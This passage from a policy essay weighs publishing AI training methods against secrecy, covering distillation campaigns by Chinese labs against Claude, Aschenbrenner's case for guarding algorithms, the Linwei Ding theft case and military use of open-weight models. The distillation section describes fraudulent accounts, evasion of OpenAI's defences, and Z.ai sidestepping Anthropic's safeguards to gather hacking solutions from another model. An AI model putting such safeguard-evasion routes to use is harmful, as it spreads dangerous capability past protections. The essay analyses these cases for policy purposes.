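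There is much less evidence about misuse. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had received requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police and from an IT operator handling data from a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry. DeepSeek had secretly forwarded these requests to Claude, so they show who chose DeepSeek's service but not what people do with its downloaded models. Google found malware that used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder, but Alibaba released that model before R1. People have very likely misused R1 and its successors on private machines, but the cases above would have been possible without R1's recipe.

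### Is the release of weights to blame?

A critic of secrecy can reply that the lab that releases the weights is at fault, not the one that published the method. This is a good argument about where to put safeguards, because the lab that trains a model can filter its data, test it as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, or keep the weights private, while the inventor of a method can do none of this for a model somebody else trains.

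A publisher has no control over what its readers release, but this is a weaker argument for publishing if the publisher knows that several capable labs routinely give away their best models. A free model that uses its method is then a foreseeable result, whoever deserves the blame. The publisher still has to consider how much sooner that model will appear because of the publication.

Withholding o1's training method probably delayed malicious actors' access to a similar model by a few months at most. OpenAI withheld both the method and the weights, and DeepSeek released a free model of similar ability four months after the o1 preview. Even with the full method, DeepSeek would have needed some of that time to train and test its model, so secrecy accounts for only part of the delay.

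Other methods may be harder to rediscover. GRPO is simple, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems was an obvious thing to try once people knew it worked. A method that took years of failed full-scale experiments to find might stay secret much longer if unpublished, so publishing it would bring forward the release of free models by more time.

A government could also try to keep rival labs' models from reaching attackers by forbidding the release of dangerous weights. Publishing a method would then be safer, but only if the rule covered every lab that could use the method, because a single capable lab in another country could still release a model that attackers could use.

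### What labs get from each other's models

A lab can use distillation to gain capability even from a rival that publishes nothing. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was using distillation as part of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. OpenAI had detected new ways of getting around its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's September report named four more companies and reported much larger numbers.

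| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No new figure |
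| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure, but accused of buying other people's exchanges with Claude |

In between, Anthropic had complained about Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) reports that the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two figures shouldn't be added.

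Anthropic says it identified the first three labs from internet addresses, details of their requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It described this evidence but didn't publish it. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests how much the labs valued Claude.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, assessed the February accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. This was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. Overall, he did not consider distillation crucial to these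 labs' post-training.

Lambert's judgement of DeepSeek may have been too dismissive. At his own rate of tokens per exchange, 150,000 exchanges could contain up to 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the roughly 4.3 billion in the examples DeepSeek had used to distil R1 into six smaller models. However, DeepSeek partly used Claude to grade answers, and grades are usually short. In any case, Lambert wrote before Anthropic published its September figure for DeepSeek, which is 80 times as high.

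Other outside commentators differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. Just Security, a law and policy site, concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that answers from a frontier model are a very good starting point for teaching another model to reason, but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese labs' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to frontier models would be a temporary setback, and worse for independent labs than for large technology companies. These views are compatible, because distillation can save a lab months of work without explaining most of what its models can do.

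Distillation also has limits. A model trained on another's answers can get worse for reasons that are hard to predict, so using such answers well is a research problem. In large-scale reinforcement learning, the model has to learn mostly from its own attempts, which a lab can't get from Claude and which take most of the compute to produce. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a White House memo which warned that distilled products could appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks". A model can match the original on those benchmarks and still be worse at most other work.

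Distillation matters for misuse because it transfers a model's skills without its safeguards. In its September report, Anthropic said that distilling a frontier model can help another model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges used for training contain little about those subjects. It gave no figures, so it's impossible to judge how large the effect is.

The report also describes a more direct case, in which Z.ai researchers wrote hacking exercises based on public records of software flaws before the company released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. They collected another American lab's solutions to these exercises and used Claude mainly to grade them. They had first tried Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. This is close to the full indirect route, since hacking skill passed from closed models to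 a lab that releases its weights. Anthropic doesn't show that GLM-5.3 became better at hacking as a result, or that anyone has used it in an attack.

Once a lab has released a model's weights, others can distil the model openly. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American start-up that pre-trained its model Inkling independently and then began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid such use of their models' outputs. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects more labs to use open-weight models as teachers, since the best ones are now very strong.

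A closed lab that worries about the indirect route therefore has to protect its model's answers as well as its method. Hiding the model's raw reasoning and checking who its customers are may achieve more than leaving a learning rate out of a paper. Even then, one careful company can't stop distillation alone, because rivals can switch to models with weaker safeguards, as Z.ai did.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for guarding methods

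A state can have both the money to use any published training method and the intent to use the resulting model against others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was concerned about such states in Situational Awareness (2024). He argued that American labs should protect their "algorithmic secrets" from China immediately, even before they could properly protect their model weights.

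He started from an estimate that better methods make training about threefold more efficient each year, or half an order of magnitude. If a lab could keep t years of such progress secret, its advantage would be

10^(0.5t)

which is tenfold after two years and a hundredfold after four. He compared this with American restrictions on chip exports, which he guessed had made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. In his view, the United States was accepting large costs to keep chips from China while letting methods of equal value leak.

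Aschenbrenner also thought that labs would soon run out of useful text to train on. He thought reinforcement learning and synthetic data might get them past this "data wall", but more compute alone would not. A country without these methods could then be stuck, however many chips it had. The labs were already developing the methods, while the models he considered truly dangerous were still years away. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without its recipe would do little for the Chinese government.

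He believed secrecy was practical because only a few dozen people at a lab needed to know the important details of any one breakthrough. He pointed to trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could explain in an hour. He also hoped American developers would have a lead of one or two years, which would give them time to make very powerful systems safe. He expected them to take less care over safety if their lead was only a month or two.

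This is consistent with the critics' point about poorly resourced attackers. Aschenbrenner worries that terrorists will steal a finished model, but he argues for hiding methods from a rival that can build its own model.

One of his predictions has held up poorly. He expected closed models to pull far ahead of open ones because the leading labs had stopped publishing, unless their secrets leaked. The labs did stay secretive, yet Epoch AI put the gap at about four months in 2026. Leaks may explain this, but so could distillation and independent rediscovery, and o1 shows how quickly a hidden method can lose its value. Secrecy about methods alone now looks unlikely to give a lab a lasting lead equivalent to having ten or a hundred times as much compute.

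Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the labs with the most compute have produced many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, and describes replicating such innovations as one way for poorer labs to keep up. If that's right, most of the help from a published frontier method goes to labs with less compute. Some of those labs are in countries that the publisher's government considers hostile.

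Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stolen weights are worth less when free models are only a few months behind. He thinks a hostile state would gain most from stealing a model that its developer uses internally to speed up AI research. That state would be stealing weights to produce methods, so the distinction between secret weights and secret methods may become less useful as models do more of the research.

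### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft of AI know-how is Linwei Ding's from Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the software that lets them communicate, and the system that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. The theft did not involve model weights or, as far as the published charges show, a recipe for any particular model. A newcomer with DeepSeek's report would struggle most with the kind of engineering these pages described.

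Ding wanted Google's technology for Zhisuan, a Chinese start-up he founded while still at Google, which planned to build systems for training large models. In a 2023 document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company boasted of experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Prosecutors argued that Ding also meant to help the Chinese government. His application to a state programme for technology talent promised to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the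 government would benefit. In September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison for the thefts. The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says that Ding is appealing against his conviction.

The dispute over the state's role has continued outside the court. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three firms linked to it. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements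 had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets.

Ding's case fits the critics' view that people who want methods are mostly commercial rivals. Zhisuan is now defunct, and nobody has shown that the stolen files helped anyone train or misuse a model. But the case is weak evidence about intelligence agencies, because Ding was an employee who saved files to a personal account, and a competent spy service might take similar files without ever being prosecuted.

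### Armies that use open-weight models

Armed forces have found published model weights sufficient for some purposes. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said that its licence forbade this use and dismissed the model as outdated, but it could not withdraw weights that people had already downloaded. Days later, Meta made an exception allowing American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

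Reuters later found DeepSeek's name in Chinese military research papers, patents and purchasing records. In early 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, showed an autonomous combat support vehicle and said it used DeepSeek's technology. China keeps secret how far its army has deployed such systems, so these records are better evidence of interest than of military power.

ChatBIT's developers needed Llama's weights, a fine-tuning method that takes fairly little compute, and data that only an army would have. They didn't need to know how Meta had trained Llama. A military that wants an assistant, a translator or an image analyst can probably build one the same way. The people who sought training methods, such as Ding and the labs that copied DeepSeek-V3, wanted to train models or build the machines for training them.

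A powerful state contains both rival labs and malicious actors. Its labs can turn a published method into a strong model, which its army or police can then use. The release of weights is therefore less to blame for misuse by states than for misuse by criminals. If every Chinese lab stopped publishing its weights, a fraudster abroad would lose access to the labs' new models, but the Chinese government could still ask for them.
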